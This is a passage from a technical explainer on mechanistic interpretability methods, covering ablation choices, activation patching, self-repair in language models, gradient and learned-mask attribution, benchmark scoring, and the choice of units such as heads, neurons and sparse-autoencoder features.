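where $M(x)$ is the full model's prediction and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the altered prediction departs from it. Their argument starts from two ways in which a replacement can do harm. Deletion removes information about the prompt that later parts needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in a state that it never reached in training. A constant carries no information about the prompt, whatever its value, so all constants delete equally. If one constant does more damage than another, the excess is due to spoofing.

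In the $y=2h$ example, suppose that $h$ is 1, 3, 3 and 5 on four prompts. The average squared error in $y$ is 44 under zero ablation, 16 under resampling and 8 under mean ablation, and no constant gives a lower error than the mean. The two prompts with $h=3$ contribute nothing to that 8, so a component can score 0 on one prompt and still matter over the set. Mean ablation can also be the worst of the three. Suppose that a component outputs 0 on nine prompts out of ten and 10 on the tenth, and that the next layer treats anything above 0.5 as "a name is present". The mean is 1, so mean ablation gives the wrong signal on nine prompts, while zero ablation gives it on only one.

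Spoofing seems to heavily distort ablation measurements of real components. Li and Janson measured the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences like those of Wang and colleagues. For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11% of the damage under zero ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 33% of that under mean ablation. So most of the damage measured by the other three methods probably came from the replacement value. Optimal ablation also gave the ranking of components closest to the one from patching with a matched prompt that used other names. The rank correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

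Replacing a component's output with a trained constant has two drawbacks. First, it can take much more compute than mean ablation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, trains each constant for up to 1,000 gradient steps, so the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small could take 156,000 steps, while mean ablation takes 156 runs per prompt. Second, a component that produces the same helpful output on every prompt of the task scores zero, because the best constant is the output it already produces. Zero is the right score for how much information the component carries about a particular prompt, but not for whether the model needs the component to do the task at all.

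### Noising and denoising

Patching from a matched prompt avoids much of this trouble, because the replacement differs from the original only in what the two prompts don't share. The analyst needs a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a similar corrupted prompt that doesn't. Noising copies one activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks. Denoising does the reverse to see whether the behaviour returns.

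$$N_c=\frac{m(\text{clean})-m(\text{clean}\mid c\leftarrow \text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean})-m(\text{corrupted})},\qquad
D_c=\frac{m(\text{corrupted}\mid c\leftarrow \text{clean})-m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean})-m(\text{corrupted})}$$

Noising tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour on the clean prompt, and denoising tests whether its clean activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour on the corrupted one. The three toy networks from the last section show how much the two results can differ. Both inputs are on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run.

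| Network | Noising A or B alone | Denoising A or B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 1 | 0 |
| Either enough | 0 | 1 |
| Backup | 0 | 1 |

When the output needs both of two components, breaking either one (noising) breaks the output, but restoring only one (denoising) doesn't repair it. When either component is enough, breaking one has no effect, and restoring one repairs the output. In a network that contains both arrangements, such as $Y=\min(A,B)+\max(C,D)$, noising therefore ranks A and B highest, while denoising ranks C and D highest. Someone who runs only one of the two experiments will miss half of the components.

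The backup network gives the same results as the network where either component is enough, even though B contributed nothing in the clean run. Sufficiency in the denoising sense means only that a component *could* restore the behaviour, which is not enough to explain what happened on the clean prompt.

Denoising also favours late components, because a late activation already reflects what earlier components computed. Take the induction example with the clean prompt A B C D A and the corrupted prompt E B C D F. Copying the induction head's clean output into the corrupted run restores the full lead of B over C. Copying the previous-token head's clean output does nothing, because the last token is now F and its query has no match. If the corrupted prompt had been E B C D A, either copy would have restored the lead. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat successful denoising as evidence of a cross-section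 of the mechanism, not the whole mechanism.

The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which components patching can detect. Three heads in GPT-2 small copy the right name to the output. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences by changing the second "John" to "Mary", patching with the logit difference as the metric detected one of the three. When they changed the first "John" and the "Mary" instead, almost every variant of the method detected all three.

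Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the vectors of its key words. Zhang and Nanda give evidence that this noise disrupts the network in addition to removing the information. On clean prompts, the three copying heads put 58% of their attention on the right name. Swapping names preserved that pattern with the roles exchanged, but random noise split the attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. In GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important for recalling facts as swapped prompts did. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping wherever a comparable prompt exists.

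Some models are trained on pairs that suit patching. A reward model, which scores another model's answers during training, learns from pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying such models, uses the preferred answer for the clean run and the rejected one for the corrupted run.

### Direct and total effects

The procedure so far measures a total effect, which includes the changes the component causes in every later part of the network. A direct effect counts only what the component itself adds to the logits. To measure it, the analyst replaces the activation and holds all later components at the values they had in the normal run. Because the residual stream is a sum, the analyst can also calculate the direct effect without a second run by taking the dot product of the component's output with the answer's output vector, keeping the final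 normalisation fixed.

In the induction example, the previous-token head has a total effect of 3.0 on B's lead but a direct effect of 0, because it affects the lead only through the induction head. The induction head's direct and total effects are both 3.0. Ranking heads by direct effect would leave the previous-token head out of the explanation.

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures the effect along one chosen route, from a sender $s$ to a receiver $r$:

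1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a second prompt, and save all the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with $s$ set to its value from the second prompt and every other head held at its original value. Record what $r$ computes from this.
3. Run the original prompt once more, overwrite only $r$ with the recorded value, let everything after it respond, and measure the change in the metric.

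This method takes four runs for each pair of sender and receiver, and Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They started with the logits as the receiver, found the heads that write to them, made those heads the next receivers, and worked backwards to the start of the network. Their method lets the MLP blocks between sender and receiver recompute, so an effect they call direct may pass through an MLP. Whether an effect counts as direct depends on which variables the analyst has listed, as it does in the interventionist definition of a direct cause.

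### When other components take over

On Wang and colleagues' test sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name on average, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. Using path patching to the logits, they identified the three copying heads, which they call name movers. Although these heads had the largest direct effects, replacing all three with their means reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

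When they repeated the path patching on the damaged model, heads that had contributed little before had become the main contributors. Wang and colleagues identified eight of them as backup name movers. Four behave much like the original name movers, and the other four attend to and copy names in different ways. Part of the recovery came from the two heads that normally lower the right name's score. Their negative effect shrank, and one of them began to raise the score.

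A simple ablation would therefore have measured the name movers' joint effect as about 0.2 logits out of 3.56. An analyst who trusted that result would have dropped them from the explanation, even though they do most of the copying on an ordinary prompt. This is a real-model example of the backup network described in the last section.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this behaviour came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages spare capacity. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They gave the model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured its direct effect on the top answer's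 logit and how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on 15 other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. In their worked examples, removing one attention layer led a later attention layer to contribute more, while MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit lowered it less.

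Heimersheim and Nanda give the compensation in that study as about 70% of the lost effect, which would leave 30% visible. It would be convenient to divide every ablation score by 0.3, but later evidence rules that out. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text from the training corpus instead of a narrow task. They define

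$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head with a direct effect of 0.5 is removed and the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Over a million tokens in Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, many heads showed self-repair, and so did many late heads in other models. The amount varied from head to head and, for the same head, from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so that the model did better without the head.

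Some of this repair involves no backup component at all. Before computing the logits, the network divides the final stream by a number $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the divisor falls to $S'$ and everything that remains gets larger:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

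If the logit is 10, the direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair. An explanation that attributed that part to a backup head would cite a cause that doesn't exist.

In a more recent study of a larger model, removing the right heads did destroy the behaviour. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Google's Gemma-2 9B sums whose printed answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3. After 16 examples, the model followed the pattern on 86% of new sums. Path patching pointed to six heads that carry the "+1". When they replaced the outputs of all six with those from a prompt of ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered task fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary answer to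 every sum. Replacing the outputs of six random heads changed little.

No backup restored the behaviour in the addition experiment, but it differed from the name-mover experiment in more than model size. Its replacement outputs came from ordinary sums and so indicated ordinary addition, whereas a mean over unrelated names indicates nothing in particular, and later layers may respond differently to the two. The addition experiment also removed all six heads together, so it can't show how much the other five would compensate if only one were removed. None of the self-repair figures above comes from a model with more than 7 billion parameters, and they may not hold for models many times larger.

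### Remedies and their costs

Freezing is the remedy that takes the least compute. The analyst holds later components at their normal values while removing a head, so they can't compensate and the head's score reflects what it did on this prompt. This adds little compute because the normal run has already produced those values. To stop rescaling as well, the analyst has to freeze the normalisation factor. But freezing everything leaves only the direct effect and gives heads like the previous-token head a score of zero. Freezing only the backups avoids this if the analyst knows which components they are, but, like freezing D in the toy network, it creates a state that no prompt produces.

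Another remedy is joint ablation, which removes a component and its suspected backups together. When either of two components is enough to produce the output, this matches the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, under which the pair is the cause. The group is hard to find because there are so many candidates. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and Llama-3-8B has 523,776, and a group can be larger than a pair, as with the name movers and their backups, which number eleven. Testing every subset of $n$ components takes $2^n$ runs, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution*. In practice researchers, like Wang and colleagues, remove the obvious components and then remove any others whose behavior has changed.

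The separate effects of a group's members also may not add up to their joint effect, so they can't be used to divide it among the members. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers of GPT-2 XL in groups of three, five and ten, and compared each result with the sum of the layers' individual effects. At its peak, the joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum. The effect of restoring one of these layers seems to depend on restoring the others too. The joint effect can also exceed the sum when components are backups for each other, because removing only one lets the others compensate. The excess alone isn't enough to distinguish these two cases, but comparing noising with denoising helps.

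Shapley averaging, which comes from game theory, does divide the effect. It adds the components back in every possible order and averages the change that each makes when its turn comes:

$$\phi_c=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{c\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{c\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and $v(S)$ is the metric after ablating every component outside $S$. The scores add up to the difference in the metric between the full model and the fully ablated one, and a component with a backup no longer scores zero. The exact calculation needs all $2^n$ subsets. Sampling orders at random needs fewer runs, but 1,000 orders of the heads in GPT-2 small still take about 144,000 runs per prompt, and the network is badly damaged in most of them.

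The averages also discard information that belongs in an explanation. In the toy networks, A and B each score 1/2 whether both are needed or either is enough. In the backup network, with D counted as a third component, A scores 2/3 and B and D score 1/6 each, although neither B nor D contributed on the actual prompt. For a single output, it is probably better to report a head's direct effect, its total effect and the effect of removing it together with its known backups, because these show both what the head did and what would have happened without it. For the name movers, these would be a large direct effect, a 5% drop, and a larger drop when the backups are removed too.

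## Scoring components with gradients and learned masks

Ablating components one at a time takes one run per component, and testing every combination of $n$ components takes $2^n$ runs. GPT-2 small has 36,864 MLP neurons, and even its 144 heads have about $2\times10^{43}$ combinations, so researchers often estimate the effects instead. Gradient methods score all components at once from the slope of the target metric, and mask-learning methods train the scores by gradient descent.

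### Activation difference times gradient

Suppose a component has activation $a$ on the prompt and an ablation would replace it with $a'$. For a small change, the effect on the metric $m$ is close to the size of the change times the slope:

$$s=(a-a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

If the activation is a vector, the product is a dot product. The analyst runs the model on the original prompt and on the prompt that supplies the replacement values, then uses one backward pass, the computation that finds gradients in training, to get the slope for every component. Interpretability researchers call this attribution patching. Arora and colleagues point out that it rediscovers "input times gradient", a method from 2017.

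The score is exact when the metric is linear in the activation, but it can be far off when the network's response flattens out. In the toy induction example, the previous-token head's gradient score is $4\times0.26\approx1.05$ (the change in the induction head's match times the slope), but removing the head lowers the metric by 3.0 logits.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a straight line from the replacement values to the actual ones. With $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{a}'$ standing for the activations of all the components being scored, component $c$ gets

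$$\text{IG}_c=(a_c-a'_c)\int_0^1\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_c}\Big(\mathbf{a}'+t(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{a}')\Big)\,dt$$

In practice, the analyst averages the slope at a few points on the line, using one backward pass per point. In the induction example, five evenly spaced points give a score of 2.8, and more points bring it closer to 3.0.

Three small networks show how the methods differ. The replacement value is zero in each case.

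| Network | Ablating $a$ alone | Gradient score of $a$ | Integrated gradients for $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y=\min(1,a)$ at $a=2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $y=\min(1,a+b)$ at $a=b=1$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $y=\max(0,a+b-1)$ at $a=b=1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first network, $y$ has already reached its ceiling at $a=2$, so the slope there is 0 and the gradient method gives the only cause a score of 0. From $a=0$ to $a=2$, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the change of 2 gives the correct effect of 1. Using only the slope at $a=0$ would give a score of 2, which is too high.

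The second network needs only one of its two inputs. Removing either one leaves $y$ at 1, and the slope is again 0, so ablation and the gradient method both give $a$ and $b$ scores of zero. Integrated gradients moves both inputs together and gives each 0.5, which adds up to the full effect of removing both. The third network needs both inputs, and integrated gradients again gives each 0.5. Like Shapley averages, integrated gradients gives redundant causes nonzero scores, but those scores don't distinguish them from causes that are both needed.

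The formula has two versions for activations inside a network. One moves the prompt's input vectors along the line and multiplies the average slope by the component's total change. The other, called conductance, multiplies the slope at each step by the component's change over that step and adds the results. Suppose an input $x$ goes from 0 to 1, a component computes $h=x^2$, and the output is $h^2$. The output rises by 1. Conductance gives 1, while the first version gives 0.67. Arora and colleagues call the first version mathematically incorrect, but found that the two agree strongly on real language models.

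A related method, Expected Gradients, takes the slope at one random point on the line for each example and averages over many examples. It needs only one backward pass per example. This works well for explaining a behaviour across many examples, but one random point gives a poor estimate for a single output.

### Relevance propagation

Layerwise relevance propagation also passes credit backwards from the output, but it uses different rules at the network's nonlinear steps to keep the total the same from layer to layer. Arora and colleagues describe several versions for language models, which differ mainly in how they treat attention.

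RelP treats the attention pattern as a constant. This avoids the flat part of the softmax, but it also gives components no credit for changing where a head attends. In the toy induction example, the previous-token head would score 0, because it affects the answer only by directing the induction head's attention to B. AttnLRP keeps some of that credit. GIM computes the slope of a softened softmax, in which the matches are divided by 2. That change alone would raise the previous-token head's score from 1.05 to about 1.9.

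### Learning a mask

Mask learning gives each component a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and mixes its own output with the replacement value:

$$h^*=\alpha\,h+(1-\alpha)\,h'$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts the masks to preserve the behaviour, while a penalty pushes the masks towards 0. The components to cite are those whose masks stay near 1. Because this procedure removes many components together, it can account for interactions that single ablations miss.

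To learn a mask, the analyst has to tune the penalty and run training again for each circuit size, and training can be unstable. Redundancy is also a problem. In $y=\min(1,a+b)$, keeping only $a$ or only $b$ preserves the output equally well and incurs the same penalty, so the mask may select one of them for reasons unrelated to the network.

Zhang and colleagues list mask-learning methods for input features and for components but none for training examples, probably because every change to a mask over training data would require retraining the model.

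### Matryoshka Attribution

Arora and colleagues designed Matryoshka Attribution to learn one ranking that serves for every circuit size. Each component has a score $s_c$, and a budget $k$ sets how many components to keep. The masks are

$$\alpha_c=\sigma(s_c+b_k),\qquad \sum_c\alpha_c=k$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $b_k$ is whatever shift makes the masks add up to $k$. For three components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives masks of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. A budget of 2 gives 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every mask grows with the budget, so the components that a small budget favours remain in the larger circuits, like nested Russian dolls.

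Training works as follows:

1. Set all scores to 0.
2. Draw a random budget $k$ between 1 and one less than the number of components, and draw a pair of matched prompts.
3. Compute the masks for that budget.
4. Run the model on the first prompt, mixing each component's output with its activation on the second prompt.
5. Measure how strongly the model still prefers the first prompt's answer.
6. Find the slope of this result with respect to each score, adjust the scores to improve it, and return to step 2.

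The analyst sorts the components by score and can take the top 5 or the top 500 from the same list. Ranking heads and MLP blocks took 500 training steps on each task, and ranking the connections between them took 5,000.

The method is closely related to integrated gradients. All scores are equal on the first step, so each of the $n$ components has a mask of $k/n$, and drawing $k$ at random picks a random point on the path between the replaced network and the intact one. Arora and colleagues prove that, under plain gradient descent, the expected scores after this step are a version of integrated gradients that gives more weight to the middle of the path and subtracts the average score. In later steps the masks are no longer equal, so the method measures each component's slope in a network that has already lost most of its low-ranked components.

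Arora and colleagues learn one ranking for a whole dataset and leave rankings for individual examples to future work. This limits the ranking's use for explaining a single output, because a head that matters on one unusual prompt could rank low.

### Results on the circuit-localization benchmark

The circuit-localization track of MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods of this kind on twelve combinations of model and task. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and the tasks include choosing the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks either components or edges, which are the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked ones as the circuit, at several sizes from 0.1% to 100%, and replaces the rest with activations from a matched prompt. At each size it measures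 faithfulness, defined here as the fraction of the full model's logit difference that the circuit retains. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size.

In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported that the edge version of Matryoshka Attribution led the official leaderboard, which uses a secret test set, with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. Its lead over the runner-up ranged from 46% to 343% across the combinations. The leaderboard accepts new entries, so the order may have changed since. On the public test set, the method also significantly outperformed all the baselines that Arora and colleagues had tuned themselves, for both components and edges.

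A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1, so a CPR of 5.6 doesn't mean that the circuits reproduce the model well. Scores above 1 come from leaving out components that oppose the answer, like the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the right name's logit. Matryoshka Attribution's training maximises the logit difference over randomly drawn circuit sizes, which is almost the same quantity that CPR measures. Its high score is therefore good evidence that it finds components supporting the answer, but an explanation may also need to cite the ones opposing it.

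Arora and colleagues themselves criticise CPR for two reasons. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for failures at others. Suppose method A's circuits have a faithfulness of 0 up to 10% of the edges and 3 at 20% and 50%, while method B's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size. A scores about 2.05 and B about 1. B would do better on MIB's other measure, CMD, which is the area between the curve and 1. Lower is better on CMD, and B would score 0 and A about 1.3.

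Second, half of the area comes from circuits with more than 50% of the components or edges, and only a tenth comes from circuits with 10% or less. Even a random ranking gets an area of about 0.25.

They therefore propose a measure called compactness, which records how often a circuit prefers the right answer and gives small circuits much more weight. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution beats integrated gradients for some kinds of component and falls slightly behind for others, though it moves ahead if training draws small budgets more often. Compactness is the more relevant measure for someone who can cite only a few causes, and it shows a much smaller advantage over integrated gradients than the leaderboard does.

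Arora and colleagues also compared how the methods rank individual components. The gradient methods that performed poorly ranked attention heads much as Matryoshka Attribution did, but ranked MLP blocks differently. The stronger methods, including direct patching, Expected Gradients, AttnLRP and other learned masks, gave rankings similar to Matryoshka Attribution's. An analyst who has only simple gradient scores should therefore check the MLP blocks by patching, which takes little compute because GPT-2 small has only 12 MLP blocks and Llama-3.1-8B has 32.

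### Scores that change with the data

Scores can also vary with the choice of prompts. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, computed integrated-gradient scores for edges on ten random resamples of the same training data. Scores were positive on some resamples and negative on others for 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the name task and 6.5% of edges in Qwen-2.5 on multiple-choice questions. An explanation could therefore cite one of these edges as supporting the answer when other prompts from the same task would have given it a negative score.

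Nikankin and colleagues address this by keeping an edge only if a confidence interval around its average score lies entirely on one side of a threshold. Adding this filter to the standard selection method improved CPR on all six combinations in the validation data, for example from 2.93 to 3.19 for GPT-2 small on the name task. The filter is looser than it appears because they divide the spread between resamples by the square root of the number of resamples, so drawing more resamples narrows the interval without adding any data.

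Nikankin and colleagues also tried choosing edges with an exact optimiser, which finds the connected circuit with the highest total score for a given size. This gave much higher totals than the usual step-by-step selection, but the circuits were only slightly more faithful. They conclude that the scores differ from the edges' true importance. Adding up separate scores would also miss redundancy and other interactions between edges, even if each score were accurate.

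Combining methods is another way to reduce errors. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that this and filtering out unstable components were particularly effective in a competition based on MIB. One entry, also titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, took the average, minimum or maximum of the scores that different methods gave each edge. The minimum is the cautious choice because an edge ranks high only if every method scores it highly. But if one method is a simple gradient score, the minimum will also exclude a cause like $a$ in $\min(1,a)$.

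### An impossibility theorem

Integrated gradients is popular partly because it is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline, the set of replacement values. It is linear if, in a model that adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the score it would have had alone. SHAP, which applies Shapley averaging to input features, has both properties too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that complete and linear methods can be no better than guessing at some of the questions people use them to answer.

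Suppose two models each take one feature $x$, with a baseline of 0 and an input of $x=2$. Model F computes $x/2$. Model G computes $2x$ up to $x=1$ and $3-x$ after that. Both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at $x=2$, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both models. But raising $x$ slightly from 2 raises F's output and lowers G's. A user can't work out from the score which way to change the feature, but can from the plain gradient, which is 0.5 for F and −1 for G.

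The theorem generalises this example. Suppose a user wants to know whether a model behaves in one way or another near $x$, and decides by looking only at the scores. Specificity is the probability of correctly accepting the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly detecting the second, each taken for the worst model of its kind. For any complete and linear method,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

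Guessing by coin toss achieves equality. The theorem requires that the baseline include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about and that the class of possible models include bent lines like G. Neural networks easily satisfy the second condition.

A worst-case result might not matter for ordinary networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attribution methods could tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images.

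The theorem concerns small changes to input features, while most questions about components concern removal. In the one-feature example, the score of 1 equals the effect of replacing the feature with its baseline value. With several components, scores can still mislead about removal. Integrated gradients gives $a$ and $b$ 0.5 each in both $\min(1,a+b)$ and $(a+b)/2$, but removing $a$ alone doesn't change the output of the first network and lowers the output of the second by 0.5.

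Arora and colleagues reply that the theorem doesn't apply to Matryoshka Attribution, because its scores are neither complete nor linear. Adding 10 to every score leaves all the masks unchanged, so the total of the scores has no meaning. Their more substantial reply is that they followed the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues to state the task precisely and then look for a method that optimises it directly. This reply is convincing for the task the method trains on, which is finding components that preserve an answer when the others take their values from a matched prompt. But a method can still fail even if the theorem doesn't apply to it, and the ranking may be of little use for a different question, such as what a slight increase in one head's output would do.

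Bilodeau and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simpler approach, running the model repeatedly with altered values. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature, and a user wants to detect whether changing the feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five random tests of a single feature would detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features that can vary together, they estimate that roughly 20,000 tests are needed. Direct testing is therefore practical for a short list of candidates but not for a whole network, so gradient and mask scores are most useful for drawing up that list.

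## Choosing the unit: heads, neurons, features or weights

A ranking of candidate causes depends on which units the analyst chose to rank. The same step of a computation can be described as an attention head, a few dozen neurons, a direction in the residual stream or several thousand weights, and each description may pass an ablation test. Proportionality favours the unit with just enough detail to explain the effect. But units also differ in how cleanly an experiment can isolate them and in how much of the computation they leave out.

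| Unit | Intervention that tests it | What the citation leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head or MLP block | Replace its whole output | Which of the things it computes made the difference |
| Neuron | Replace one number | The same concept's share in other neurons |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Change its activation and keep everything else | Whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct |
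| Subspace | Replace the activation along a few directions | The other directions, which may push the output back |
| Group of weights | Set them to zero or to their values at an earlier checkpoint | The prompt, and other weights that could do the same job |

### Heads and neurons

Heads and MLP blocks are parts of the architecture, so finding them requires no extra training. Replacing a head's whole output covers everything the head did but can't separate its different functions. In GPT-2 small, four heads in layers 7 and 8 send the name movers a signal about which name to avoid. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) reports that most of that signal concerns position, meaning whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence. An analyst who patches one of these heads from an unrelated prompt replaces the position signal along with everything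 else the head carries. The result supports the claim that the head mattered, but doesn't establish that it mattered because it carried the position signal.

Neurons are much smaller units, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons. If French text activates neurons 1 and 2, and legal text activates neurons 1 and 3, ablating neuron 1 weakens both concepts without removing either.

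### Sparse-autoencoder features and their error term

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts as separate units. From an activation $x$ it computes a long list of feature activations $f$, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from them:

$$f=g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad x=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+\varepsilon$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function that sets most entries to zero, $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, the part of $x$ that the features don't reproduce. To test a feature, the analyst changes $f_i$ and keeps every other term, including $\varepsilon$, at its original value. If the analyst instead runs the model on the reconstruction alone, the result also includes the effect of deleting $\varepsilon$.

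Suppose an activation adds 4.0 logits to the answer's lead, of which a "repeated surname" feature supplies 2.5, other features 0.5 and the error term 1.0. An explanation that cites features then covers three-quarters of the effect, and nobody can say what the remaining quarter represents. In their work on Matryoshka Attribution, Arora and colleagues give the error term its own attribution score, so readers can at least see how much the features leave unexplained.

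Features can also be poor units. One concept may split into several narrower features, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one, so that a "starts with D" feature fails to activate on "Digital" because a "Digital" feature activates instead. Barez and colleagues also list duplicate features and features that differ between training runs with different random seeds. Changing such a feature still affects the model, but if a second autoencoder trained on the same activations lacks the feature, there is less reason to think that the network itself computes with it.

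### Attribution graphs

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a method that uses learned features to explain single outputs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. Substituting these reconstructions for the MLP blocks gives a replacement model.
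2. For the prompt in question, freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model, and add error nodes that make up the difference between the real and the reconstructed MLP outputs. The result gives exactly the original logits on this prompt.
3. Draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the output logits. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

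$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all the linear paths between them. A source with activation 3 and weight 0.5 adds 1.5 to the target's input. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the feature applies its threshold.

4. Prune the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output, then group similar features by hand and label the groups.

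Freezing makes the edges exact within the graph, but, as in RelP, the graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did. For example, when Ameisen and colleagues' model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspect that it acts mainly through attention patterns. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) described a way to explain attention patterns by interactions between features and add these explanations to the graphs.

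Without the error nodes, the largest replacement model for an 18-layer test network predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate the figure. Pruning typically cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the explained behaviour by 20%, but a pruned graph often still had hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A diagram small enough to understand must therefore simplify much further, and it depends on which features the analyst decided to group.

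Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million features. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", as well as a more direct path. They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the original model and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step because the intervention tested a specific prediction about the output.

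Some of these tests are less informative, because the analysts hold the activations before a chosen layer at the altered values, so changes in features before that layer agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. They estimate, though they say this is hard to quantify, that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases are successes, and even in those they believe they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The quarter is the relevant figure for someone who has to explain one particular output, because they can't choose an easier prompt.

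### The return to neurons

If neurons were good enough units, a replacement model and its error nodes would be unnecessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons put neurons at a disadvantage by using the entries of an MLP block's output. Their own analysis uses the values between the block's two matrices. The nonlinear function acts on each of those values separately, which should make concepts more likely to line up with single neurons.

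They tested Llama 3.1 8B on sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete". Switching to the inner values made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and replacing integrated gradients with RelP closed the remaining gap to sparse-autoencoder features. About 200 neurons then reproduced almost all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating them removed almost all of it. The model has about 459,000 neurons at each token position. On questions like the one about Dallas, they also found small sets of neurons for steps such as getting from a city to its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the answer.

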